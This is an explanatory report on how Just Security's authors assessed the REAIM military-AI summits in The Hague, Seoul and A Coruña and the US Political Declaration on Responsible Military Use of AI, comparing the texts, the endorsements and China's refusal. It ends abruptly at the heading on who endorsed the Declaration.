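# Just Security on the REAIM summits and the US Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 to 2024

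## What were the summits and the Declaration, and who wrote about them for Just Security?

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) are international conferences where governments, companies, academics and campaigners discuss how armed forces should develop and use artificial intelligence. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first, in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, together with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. Spain hosted a third in A Coruña in February 2026. The first two summits each produced a document for states to endorse, the Call to Action in The Hague and the Blueprint for Action in Seoul. A state that endorses a document declares political support for it without taking on a legal obligation.

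On the last day of the Hague summit, the United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of guidelines for armed forces that is also not legally binding. The United States revised it in November 2023 and gathered endorsements from other states. The Declaration was a separate American initiative, not a summit document, and neither it nor the Call to Action refers to the other.

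### Just Security and its authors

Just Security is an online forum for analysis of national security law and policy. It began publishing in September 2013 and moved to the Reiss Center on Law and Security at New York University School of Law in 2018, according to *Broadening the Conversation*, a profile Orey (2022) wrote for the law school. The center describes the forum as editorially independent. Its contributors include former officials, academics and lawyers from advocacy groups, and its readers include diplomats who negotiate texts like the Declaration. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then a United Nations special rapporteur, told Orey that ambassadors and their experts read the site and that it influences them.

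Five items from 2023 and 2024 deal with the summits and the Declaration:

- **6 March 2023.** Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham, *Latin America and Caribbean Nations Rally Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which a Harvard Law School clinic republished as *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. The article reports a regional call for a treaty and criticises the Dutch and American texts.
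- **13 March 2023.** Tobias Vestner and Juliette François-Blouin, *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. An account of the Hague summit.
- **5 September 2024.** Tobias Vestner and Simon Cleobury, *Putting the Second REAIM Summit into Context*. A preview of Seoul.
- **12 September 2024.** *Strategic Risks of AI and Recapping the 2024 REAIM Summit*, a podcast in which Paras Shah interviews Brianna Rosen.
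- **26 September 2024.** Brianna Rosen and Tess Bridgeman, *Rethinking Responsible Use of Military AI*. A short page with videos of their Seoul panels and links to the two items before it.

Docherty and Wareham write as advocates of a treaty. Both worked in the arms division of Human Rights Watch, Docherty as a senior researcher and Wareham as advocacy director, and Docherty also taught at the Harvard clinic. Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 200 non-governmental organisations that wants binding international law on autonomous weapons. Docherty had addressed the Costa Rican conference at the centre of their article. On the day the article appeared, Wareham told diplomats negotiating in Geneva that Human Rights Watch backed the campaign's call for a treaty (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

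Vestner, François-Blouin and Cleobury wrote from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats and officers. Vestner directs its research and policy advice department, Cleobury heads its work on arms control and disarmament, and François-Blouin was a project officer. They focus more on how the diplomatic processes fit together than on arguing for one outcome. Vestner and Cleobury's 2024 preview draws on conversations with diplomats and the summit's organisers. They mistakenly give 57 as the number of states that attended the Hague summit. That is the number that endorsed the Call to Action, and Vestner had earlier reported that 80 states took part in the governmental meeting. They also date an Austrian conference on autonomous weapons to April 2023 instead of April 2024.

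Rosen is a senior fellow at Just Security, and Bridgeman is its co-editor-in-chief. Both had worked on national security in the Obama White House, and both spoke at the Seoul summit. Rosen also sat on a panel there that the British government sponsored. Her podcast interview, recorded within days of her return, is therefore a participant's account.

The editors' disclaimer, which the document library Policy Commons reproduces, attributes the views on the site to individual authors writing in a personal capacity, so it would be a mistake to write that "Just Security argued" anything about the summits. The Geneva Centre attaches a similar notice to Vestner and François-Blouin's article. The site also published differing views before the summits. Its tag page on lethal autonomous weapons lists two articles published within a few months of each other in 2015, one urging the United States to stop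 tiptoeing around "killer robots" and another suggesting that regulation might be smarter than a ban.

### Military AI and autonomous weapons

Military AI covers any use of AI by armed forces, and much of it is not directly connected with firing weapons. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law, lists communications, logistics, planning, surveillance and training among the uses. Autonomous weapons are a small part of this field, and much of the disagreement among Just Security's authors is about whether diplomats should concentrate on these weapons or on military AI as a whole.

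Military AI includes tools that are not autonomous weapons. Payroll software that flags errors in soldiers' pay is military AI, and nobody proposes a weapons treaty to deal with it. A program that scans aerial footage and gives an analyst a list of possible targets is a decision support system. It does not apply force itself, and people decide whether to strike. Stop Killer Robots cites Israel's use of such a system in Gaza to suggest human targets, and American use in Iraq and Syria to identify military objects. An example of an autonomous weapon is a drone that a soldier launches towards an area, where it finds and attacks a vehicle without anyone confirming the choice.

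The Pentagon drew this line in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon that can do this counts as autonomous even if a supervisor could interrupt it.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot. The operator must select a specific target, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a given model in a valley is autonomous, because choosing a model doesn't count as selecting a target under the directive.

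The target-suggesting program is hard to classify. If it is built into a weapon, the directive allows it as a function of a semi-autonomous system. If it runs on an analyst's workstation, the directive may not cover it, because the Pentagon excluded systems that are not weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, discusses treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. CSIS notes that this would require a new definition. Rosen made a related complaint in 2024, when she told Shah that the debate had focused on weapons and neglected decision support systems.

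There is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons. Docherty and Wareham describe them as systems that would select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs, which is close to the Pentagon's wording but emphasizes the sensor. Diplomats in Geneva had not agreed on the term's meaning by late 2023, and Tan (2026) was still writing about the lack of agreement for Just Security in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The 2023 definition is the relevant one for the period of the summits.

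### The Convention, its expert group and the consensus rule

Before 2023, diplomats discussed military AI mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its member states began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts on them in December 2016. Despite its name, the group is a meeting of state delegations. In official documents, diplomats call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

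The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision that every other state supports. In practice, a proposal either fails or loses the parts its firmest opponent will not accept. At the May 2023 session, for example, the United States and six other states proposed draft articles based on existing law, and other governments and the chair had different proposals. The group adopted none of them and endorsed four sets of non-binding conclusions about complying with existing international law. According to Docherty and Wareham, a handful of military powers, notably Russia, had repeatedly blocked moves towards treaty negotiations since 2021.

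The group is best known for its 11 guiding principles, which the CCW's member states endorsed in 2019. The principles affirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons, and that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use them. They are not legally binding. When Docherty and Wareham wrote in March 2023, the principles were still the last substantive agreement the talks had produced.

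The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* (2024) explains that REAIM differed from this forum by covering the full range of military AI and considering voluntary measures. Programs that suggest targets, which are at best on the edge of the CCW's mandate, were clearly part of the agenda in The Hague and Seoul. The summits could not adopt binding law, and their hosts did not try to.

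### Where "responsible AI" came from

In the military context, responsible AI means allowing armed forces to use AI subject to principles such as testing, oversight and accountability. The approach came from the Pentagon. Vestner and François-Blouin trace it to Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012, while the American Society of International Law's note starts with the Pentagon's 2018 AI strategy. The accounts are compatible, since the directive dealt with weapons and the strategy with AI across the department.

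The directive works mainly through procedure. Designers must build weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force, and the department must test weapons under realistic conditions. Under the 2023 version, most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter use. Some defensive systems are exempt, including supervised weapons that shoot down incoming missiles to protect a manned base or ship. The Pentagon updated the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who headed the responsible policy office, told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change" and that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) reviewed the new text with the Harvard clinic, found shortcomings similar to those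 in the 2012 version, and urged the United States to adopt prohibitions in national law.

The department was ready to accept some risk. In the directive's glossary, it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body to the Pentagon, recommended five ethical principles for AI in general, and the department adopted them in February 2020. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported at the time that the principles apply to both combat and non-combat functions. NATO's defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021. It contains six principles of responsible use, five of which closely resemble the American ones.

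| Pentagon, 2020 | What the Pentagon undertakes | NATO, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Responsibility and accountability |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Bias mitigation |
| Traceable | Relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods and data sources | Explainability and traceability |
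| Reliable | Each system has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life | Reliability |
| Governable | Staff can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways | Governability |
| No separate principle | The directive separately requires compliance with the law of war | Lawfulness |

Neither list rules out autonomous weapons. A drone that selects its own targets could satisfy every line of the table if its makers tested it properly and its operators could shut it down. The word "appropriate" also lets each government decide how much human judgement is enough. Supporters think this flexibility makes the principles usable by militaries, while Docherty and Wareham saw it as a way to keep building the weapons.

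NATO's adoption extended the approach to 30 allies, and Vestner and François-Blouin call the result the first multinational policy framework on responsible AI. The January 2023 update to Directive 3000.09 then added the five American principles. Three weeks later, the United States brought the same ideas to The Hague.

### Timeline, February 2023 to September 2024

- **15–16 February 2023:** The Netherlands and South Korea hold the first REAIM summit in The Hague, where 57 states endorse the Call to Action.
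- **16 February 2023:** The United States presents its draft Political Declaration.
- **24 February 2023:** At a conference in Costa Rica, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states, by the count of UNA-UK, call for a treaty on autonomous weapons in the Belén Communiqué.
- **May 2023:** The Group of Governmental Experts ends its session with non-binding conclusions.
- **July 2023:** UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls on states to conclude a treaty by 2026.
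- **October 2023:** Austria introduces the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which later wins 152 votes, as the journal *Ethik und Militär* records.
- **November 2023:** The United States finalises the Political Declaration.
- **March 2024:** States endorsing the Declaration hold their first plenary meeting.
- **April 2024:** Austria hosts a conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons.
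- **Summer 2024:** Guterres reports to the General Assembly on autonomous weapons and repeats his call for a treaty by 2026.
- **9–10 September 2024:** South Korea hosts the second REAIM summit in Seoul, which produces the Blueprint for Action.

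## How did Just Security's authors judge the summits in The Hague and Seoul?

### The Hague

Vestner and François-Blouin valued the Hague summit more for the discussion it opened than for the document it produced. About 2,000 people took part in the two-day summit, where various institutions ran around 25 public panels. On the second day, government representatives, many of them ministers, met in private. Of the 80 states at that meeting, 57 supported the Call to Action, including China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Courthouse News reported at the time that 20 attending states had not signed, for reasons that weren't clear. In their 2024 preview, Vestner and Cleobury wrote that Brazil, India and South Africa had not signed because they were cautious about building norms outside the United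 Nations, though they supported the summit.

Panel speakers spent the most time on how people and machines should work together and on "meaningful human control". Vestner and François-Blouin noticed that the conversation had moved from definitions to practice. For example, the companies behind the Future Combat Air System, a large European defence project, had set up an expert commission on responsible use. Other firms, however, seemed to build and sell without much transparency or ethical concern. The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether responsible AI could prevent unethical military uses at all.

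The two authors called the Call to Action "relatively unspecific" about concrete measures and cautious in what it committed states to. The text supports their judgment. The REAIM Call to Action (2023) has 25 points, and in the first 16 the endorsers mostly acknowledge, recognise or affirm things. The other nine mostly invite research, exchanges of good practices and national strategies. The closest the text comes to a promise about how armed forces will use AI is point 6, where endorsers undertake to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for decisions. In point 8 they accept that a military may fall behind if it adopts AI too late and may cause inadvertent harm if it adopts AI too early, a statement that rival states can all endorse. The word "weapon" doesn't appear in the text, although the Red Cross and Amnesty International had presented their positions on autonomous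 weapons in the panels.

Vestner and François-Blouin still thought the Call was politically significant, because a considerable group of states had agreed to keep military AI as a whole on the international agenda. That judgement has held up, since two more summits and a UN resolution followed.

They were less sure that the agenda was global. They concluded from the nationalities of the panel organisers and prominent speakers that Western states and their partners were largely driving the process. This evidence is indirect, but the hosts evidently saw the same problem. Before the Seoul summit they held workshops in Singapore, Santiago, Istanbul and Nairobi, and Singapore and Kenya became co-hosts. The results were modest. Vestner and Cleobury reported in 2024 that people still perceived REAIM as a mainly Western initiative. In Southeast Asia, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines endorsed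 the Seoul text, according to Harjani in *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

### What Vestner and Cleobury expected of Seoul

In the week before the Seoul summit, Vestner and Cleobury expected about 40 ministers and vice-ministers to attend. According to the South Korean figures in *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), 38 officials of ministerial rank came, among 1,952 participants from 96 countries. Vestner and Cleobury also expected the co-hosts, the Netherlands and South Korea, to take a resolution on military AI to the UN General Assembly that autumn, and the two countries did. They mentioned a plan to follow the Blueprint with a "Plan for Action" in 2025, but the third summit was delayed until February 2026 and its document had a different name.

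Just Security's authors were wrong about the endorsements, or at least too hopeful. They wrote that 35 countries, including China, had negotiated and agreed the Blueprint beforehand. China's support must therefore have looked likely, but it declined to endorse the document. The organisers also hoped to win over Brazil, India and South Africa. India attended without signing, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). Brazil and South Africa are harder to check because South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), gave the total of 61 supporting states without naming them. None of the three countries is on the official list for the 2026 summit.

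India later voted for the UN's 2025 resolution on military AI, which fits the explanation that these states preferred to work through the UN. But it also had a substantive objection. In *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025), its UN mission rejected any obligations from international human rights law in armed conflict. The Blueprint lists human rights law among the laws that AI applications must follow "as applicable".

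### What the Blueprint contains

The REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) has 20 points in three parts. Points 1 to 6 cover international peace and security. Endorsers recognise possible benefits, such as greater precision and better monitoring of arms control agreements, and risks, such as an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. They single out five uses: weapons, decision support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. In point 5 they call it especially crucial to keep human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment".

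Points 7 to 12 concern responsible AI in practice. The endorsers affirm that international law applies, that people remain accountable and cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and that the relevant staff should be able to understand and trace a system's outputs. They want "appropriate" human involvement, including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. They encourage states to develop legal reviews and confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information so that rivals are less likely to misread each other. They also stress that none of this should hamper research and innovation.

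The remaining eight points are about future governance. They cover help for developing countries, data policies and further dialogue, and acknowledge other initiatives, including the Political Declaration and the expert group in Geneva.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, presented the Blueprint as a move towards action. In Lee's Reuters report, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, he explains that the document laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make and how they could build confidence. That description is generous, because the Blueprint has no procedure for a risk assessment. Its endorsers use the word "commit" in only three of the 20 points, twice about holding further discussions and once about cooperating to reduce gaps in knowledge. Harjani thought the text was an important step but found no guidance on implementation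 in it and no institution to support the work. In 2026 Vestner and Cleobury called it "light" on how to put its actions into practice.

### Rosen's verdict and proposals

Rosen was more disappointed than the Geneva authors. She told Shah just after the summit that only about two thirds of the governments represented had endorsed principles she called "quite banal". Her fraction is right, since South Korea counted more than 90 states at the ministerial meeting and 61 supported the text. She also listed Russia among the states that did not endorse it, which was less justified because the organisers had again not invited Russia.

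Her larger complaint was the one about the debate's focus on weapons. Besides decision support systems, she thought it had neglected the effect of AI on relations between powers, and she gave several examples of what could go wrong:

- An AI warning system might mistake a show of resolve for a real escalation.
- A government that received a prediction of an attack months in advance might strike first and call it self-defence.
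- After an attack, a state could deny responsibility by claiming that someone had tampered with its software or data.
- Allies that read the law differently might be unable to run operations together, as had sometimes happened with American and European counterterrorism.

None of these scenarios requires a weapon that picks its own targets, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not address them. This is the best argument for her view, but it doesn't mean that talks on the weapons were a mistake, since a state can negotiate on both. Her criticism also fits the Geneva talks better than REAIM. Panels in The Hague had already discussed nuclear risks, and the Blueprint covers both escalation and decision support. She acknowledged this in *From Principles to Action* (2024), an article for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, though she still found the Blueprint too focused on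 the tactical level.

Rosen proposed steps that governments could take without waiting for a global agreement. They could require regular legal reviews of military systems that use AI and publish collections of real use cases. They could declassify, with redactions, their policies on AI in national security, including policies on intelligence work that feeds into targeting and on decisions to go to war. They could also work out with allies and rivals how international law applies to each kind of use, because agreeing that the law applies doesn't settle what it requires. For a program that suggests targets, for instance, lawyers might have to agree on how much an officer must check before accepting a suggestion.

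The legal reviews would be difficult to carry out. Parties to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must already review new weapons, but Harjani notes that few have the capacity to do so and that AI is much harder to isolate for review than a missile. Declassification is up to governments, which may see no advantage in it.

In the Carnegie article, Rosen went further and suggested, based on experience with drones, that policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may restrain armed forces more effectively than regulation. Her view differs somewhat from that of the campaigners for a treaty. Such policies can be specific and quick to adopt, but a new government can drop them just as quickly, as the American reversal of 2025 showed.

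### Why did China refuse?

China had endorsed the Call to Action and helped negotiate the Blueprint, but it refused to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul. Rosen took the lack of agreement as a sign that governments still disputed what "responsible AI" means, with democracies taking a more values-driven approach than authoritarian states. In *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, their 2026 preview for Just Security, Vestner and Cleobury wrote that China objected mainly to the sentence on human involvement in nuclear decisions.

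China gave no reason of its own for refusing to endorse the Blueprint. The day after the summit, a spokesperson, Mao Ning, listed China's principles for governing AI, including prudence, a "people-centered approach" and multilateralism, and said they were well recognised by other participants. The transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), contains nothing about the Blueprint. Global Times, in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), accused Reuters and other foreign media of hyping the refusal but did not explain it either.

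Rosen's explanation, a general difference over values, doesn't account for why China signed the Call to Action in 2023 but refused to sign the Blueprint in 2024. "Responsible AI" was the theme of both documents. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN, China's foreign ministry wrote that people must bear final responsibility, that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" and that military AI must comply with humanitarian law. Most of this is also in the Blueprint. Governments can use the same words and mean different things, though, and China's warning against seeking "absolute military advantage" has no counterpart in the Blueprint.

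The nuclear sentence is a better candidate because it was new in 2024. It also has some independent support: *China's nuclear noncommitment* (GZERO Media, 2024) reports that the White House had already disclosed that China declined to commit to keeping nuclear decisions in human hands.

Two months after Seoul, however, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in Lima that people and not AI should make decisions on using nuclear weapons, so China can't have objected to the basic idea for long. It may have objected to the Blueprint's broader wording. The Lima statement was about the decision itself, while the Blueprint also covers actions that inform the decision, which could include analyzing early-warning data. This is an inference, and no Chinese statement confirms it.

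The Blueprint had other new elements besides the sentence on nuclear weapons. Its endorsers also acknowledge the American Political Declaration, which China has not joined, and call for controls to keep military AI from "irresponsible actors," a term they don't define. Vestner and Cleobury's explanation is the more convincing of the two, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

### A Coruña as a test

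The text from the summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026 has no sentence on nuclear weapons, and China stayed out anyway. Removing the sentence was therefore not enough to bring China back. The nuclear explanation for Seoul could still be right, because China may have had different reasons in 2026.

More than 1,000 people from some 85 delegations attended the A Coruña summit, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine, *Revista Española de Defensa*. The outcome document, the REAIM Pathways to Action (2026), is more practical than the earlier two. Endorsers in Seoul encouraged the development of legal review procedures, while those in A Coruña invited states to conduct the reviews, test systems for defined uses, keep audit trails, report incidents and appoint a national official for responsible AI. The document partly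 reflects Rosen's proposals. It covers legal reviews and the sharing of national policies, and it says decision support should "support, not replace" human judgement, but it has no collection of use cases and no joint interpretation of the law.

Reports of how many states endorsed the document differ because the list kept growing. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, counted 35 a week after the summit. Harjani and Liu, in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), give a total of 40 as of 26 February. *Artificial Urgency* (2026), published in Just Security the following month, gives 39, probably from a slightly earlier count. The official list, *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now has 45 names, the figure Harjani used in July.

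| Summit | States attending | States endorsing | Share | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 80 | 57 | 71% | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 96 | 61 | 64% | No | Yes |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 45 | 53% | No | No |

The shares are approximate because the attendance figures for the three summits don't all measure the same thing. For example, the Hague figure is for the governmental meeting, while the Seoul figure is for the whole summit.

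*Artificial Urgency* links the fall in support to the more specific text, but notes that states had given no official reasons. The link is plausible because a government can endorse "appropriate human involvement" without changing anything, but critics can check whether it keeps audit trails. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research had warned in Seoul that going "too fast, too soon" would put many countries off.

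But the figures are weak evidence for it. The Blueprint was more specific than the Call to Action and gained four more endorsements, although the share fell. Much of the Pathways is also easy to accept, since states need only "consider" risk assessments and crisis-communication arrangements. Austria, which had not endorsed the Call to Action, endorsed the more detailed text in 2026.

The American refusal in particular probably had little to do with how detailed the document was. A few months earlier the United States had voted against a UN resolution that did little more than arrange three days of informal talks on military AI, so it would hardly have signed a vaguer document in A Coruña. Horowitz and Kahn blame geopolitics for the wider decline, saying that governments unsure of their relations with Washington hesitate to sign principles that the great powers might oppose.

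The UN may also have drawn support away from the summits. Harjani and Liu call this explanation misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea started the summits and also sponsored the UN resolutions. But states can prefer the UN regardless of who sponsors the text. In November 2025, 166 states voted for the resolution on military AI in the General Assembly's First Committee, as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Voting for more talks commits a state to less than endorsing national measures does, so the comparison doesn't show whether states prefer the forum or the content. The vote does suggest that states still support talks on military AI.

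Vestner and François-Blouin had worried about a Western-driven process. Of the 45 endorsers on the 2026 list, 31 are European, counting Turkey, Cyprus, Armenia and Georgia. Four are African and three are Latin American.

Kenya will host the fourth summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. In *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (2026), Harjani advises against making another document the summit's main aim and suggests working groups on particular problems, a permanent forum for companies and more regional consultations.

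## What did the Political Declaration ask of states, and who endorsed it?

The Declaration has two versions. The United States presented the first in The Hague in February 2023, with twelve "best practices" that mostly restated US policies. Duke University's *The law and the U.S.’ new declaration on military uses of AI*, a lawyer's commentary published the following week, reprints all twelve. Other states endorsed the second version, from November 2023, which has ten measures (A to J) and six closing commitments. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a two-page copy of the official text, *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*.

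Steene and Jenks (2023) went through the November text paragraph by paragraph in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped develop that text, but Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not. They wrote to promote the Declaration, so their commentary is most useful where they concede that a measure asks for less than a reader might think.

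### The ten measures

The measures apply to every military use of AI. Steene and Jenks list weapons, decision support systems, intelligence analysis, payroll and software that helps choose whom to promote. The measures therefore clearly cover a program that suggests targets, which is hard to place under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

| Paragraph | What states should do (November 2023) | Difference from February 2023 |
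|---|---|---|
| A | Make sure their armed forces adopt and apply the principles | February also asked states to publish principles |
| B | Take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep uses lawful, and consider using AI to protect civilians | The steps had to be "effective"; the part about civilians is new |
| C | Have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems | February specified "all" such systems |
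| D | Take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias | The steps were "deliberate" |
| E | Make sure relevant staff exercise appropriate care | Care included "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| F | Keep methods, data and documentation transparent to their own defence staff, who can audit them | February required auditability without saying for whom, and did not mention transparency |
| G | Train the people who use a system or approve its use | The reference to automation bias is new |
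| H | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses and engineer it for them | None |
| I | Test systems rigorously throughout their life, and check that self-learning systems keep their safety features | Monitoring was a requirement and is now an example |
| J | Put appropriate safeguards against failure in place, such as the ability to switch a system off | The ability to switch off was a requirement and is now an example |

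The automation bias in paragraph G is the tendency to trust a machine too much and approve its recommendations without thinking. Paragraph D covers only unintended bias because some bias is deliberate. An army short of air defence officers, for instance, might want its promotion software to favour them.

The closing commitments use "will" where the measures use "should". Endorsing states will implement the measures, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation. They will also support other efforts to keep military AI lawful, continue talking to each other, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote the measures to other countries.

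### What changed between February and November

Two of the February practices are missing from the list of ten. The negotiators removed the one on nuclear weapons and moved the one on continued discussions to the closing commitments. Those commitments include promises to keep discussing the practices and to win over others, although Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, an analysis for Lawfare, wrote that the new text "completely abandoned" them. The new text does omit a sentence saying that the discussions should cover exports of military AI.

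Depp considered all the changes except the nuclear one either improvements or very minor. He was right about automation bias but only partly right about transparency, because paragraph F now also limits the audience to a state's own defence staff. He doesn't mention the softer wording on switching systems off, or the removal from paragraph E of "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09. The negotiators did not replace that phrase, since "appropriate care" was already in the February text. Steene and Jenks do not explain the cut. Under paragraph G, trained staff should still make "context-informed judgments" about using a system. The loss matters little in practice because the phrase set no minimum, but none of the ten measures now specifies how much of a decision to use force a person must make.

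The nuclear practice asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear weapons. According to Depp, many of the states that signed were reluctant to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. Palayer and Bruun (2025) give the same explanation in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, but they cite Depp for it, so there is only one account. The explanation is believable, since Austria and Ireland, which both belong to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, endorsed the November text. Not every state without nuclear weapons can have shared the objection, though, because more than 60 governments endorsed nearly the same words in the Seoul Blueprint a year later.

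The Duke commentary raised a different problem with the sentence. Lawyers often read the mention of one thing as excluding others, so a text that requires human control only for nuclear weapons might imply that other weapons do not need it.

Depp thought the cut was understandable but regrettable, because the sentence would have limited what signatories could do with the most dangerous use of AI. In practice, it would have limited very few of them. The only nuclear-armed endorsers in November 2023 were the United States, the United Kingdom and France, and Depp quotes a joint statement in which all three had already made the same promise. States such as China, Russia, India and Pakistan, for which the promise would have been new, did not sign even without the sentence. Depp's proposal to pursue the question among the five permanent members of the Security Council would at least involve China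 and Russia.

### A program that suggests targets

Suppose an army buys software that scans drone footage and gives an analyst a ranked list of suspected rocket launchers. The analyst passes some to a commander, who decides whether to strike. If the army's government has endorsed the Declaration, seven of the ten measures matter most in this case.

The army must first define what the program is for (paragraph H), such as finding launchers on open ground in daylight. To use it to pick out individual fighters in a city, the army would have to design and test it again for that purpose. The army must test the program for its defined use before deployment and throughout its service (paragraph I). If the program keeps learning from new footage, the army must also check that it hasn't lost a safety feature, such as a filter that removes ambulances from the list.

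The army's own specialists must be able to inspect the training data and the design (F), which rules out buying a program from a company that won't explain how it works. A program that helps choose what to bomb has high consequences, so senior officials must oversee its development and deployment (C). Steene and Jenks point out that paragraph C does not cover use, so a general might approve the program once and never look at the target lists it produces.

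Under paragraph B, the army must take appropriate steps to keep its use of the program lawful. A legal review is one such step, and Steene and Jenks also mention training in the law of war and procedures for reporting violations. Under paragraph G, the analyst and the commander both need training so that they know, for example, that the program confuses launchers with cement mixers, and don't accept its first suggestion automatically. Under paragraph J, the army needs safeguards in case the program fails, such as a way to withdraw it from every unit at once.

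An army that did all this conscientiously would make fewer mistakes than one that used the software without these precautions. But if tests showed that one suggestion in ten was wrong, the army would find no threshold in the Declaration for deciding whether that was acceptable. Steene and Jenks explain that testing and safeguards should be stricter where failure would do more harm. That principle is sensible, but each government decides for itself how to apply it. The Declaration also sets no minimum time for checking a suggestion. One army could give its analysts an hour per target and another twenty seconds, and both could say they had trained their staff to resist automation bias.

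Other countries would have trouble telling the two armies apart. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that paragraph F does not require a state to let anyone outside its defence establishment understand or audit its systems. There are no inspections or reports to a committee. The only obligation to outsiders is to release appropriate information, and the government that owns the program decides what is appropriate. Kahn (2024), who supports the Declaration, thought in *How the United States Can Set International Norms for Military Use* that its members still had to find a way to measure progress.

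### Legal duties among the voluntary measures

Michael Schmitt, an expert on the law of armed conflict, agreed with the content of the February text but had a different concern. In an email that the Duke University commentary quotes, he worried that states might conclude that everything in a non-binding document is optional, when some of it is already law. The law requires states to review new weapons, including those that use AI, and requires a commander who brings a destructive AI system into battle to have an appropriate understanding of how it is likely to behave there. Schmitt wanted a caveat saying that a practice may reflect binding law even though the document is voluntary. Some states had added such a caveat to the UN's voluntary norms for cyber operations.

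Steene and Jenks write that the Declaration neither adds to nor alters states' legal obligations, and that the basic principles of the law of armed conflict bind every state. The November preamble is broader than the February one. In February, the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) required that AI in armed conflict comply with humanitarian law. The November text says that military use of AI "must be in compliance with applicable international law" in general.

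This shows that the drafters did not mean to turn law into advice, but it doesn't fully answer Schmitt's point. The statement about existing obligations is in a commentary, and the Declaration itself still doesn't say which measures reflect legal duties. A reader of paragraph B could take a legal review to be one option among several, a misunderstanding that one more sentence in the Declaration would have prevented. Steene and Jenks make that reading easier by listing alternatives, but training courses are no substitute for a review when a state has a legal duty to review its weapons.

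### Who endorsed it

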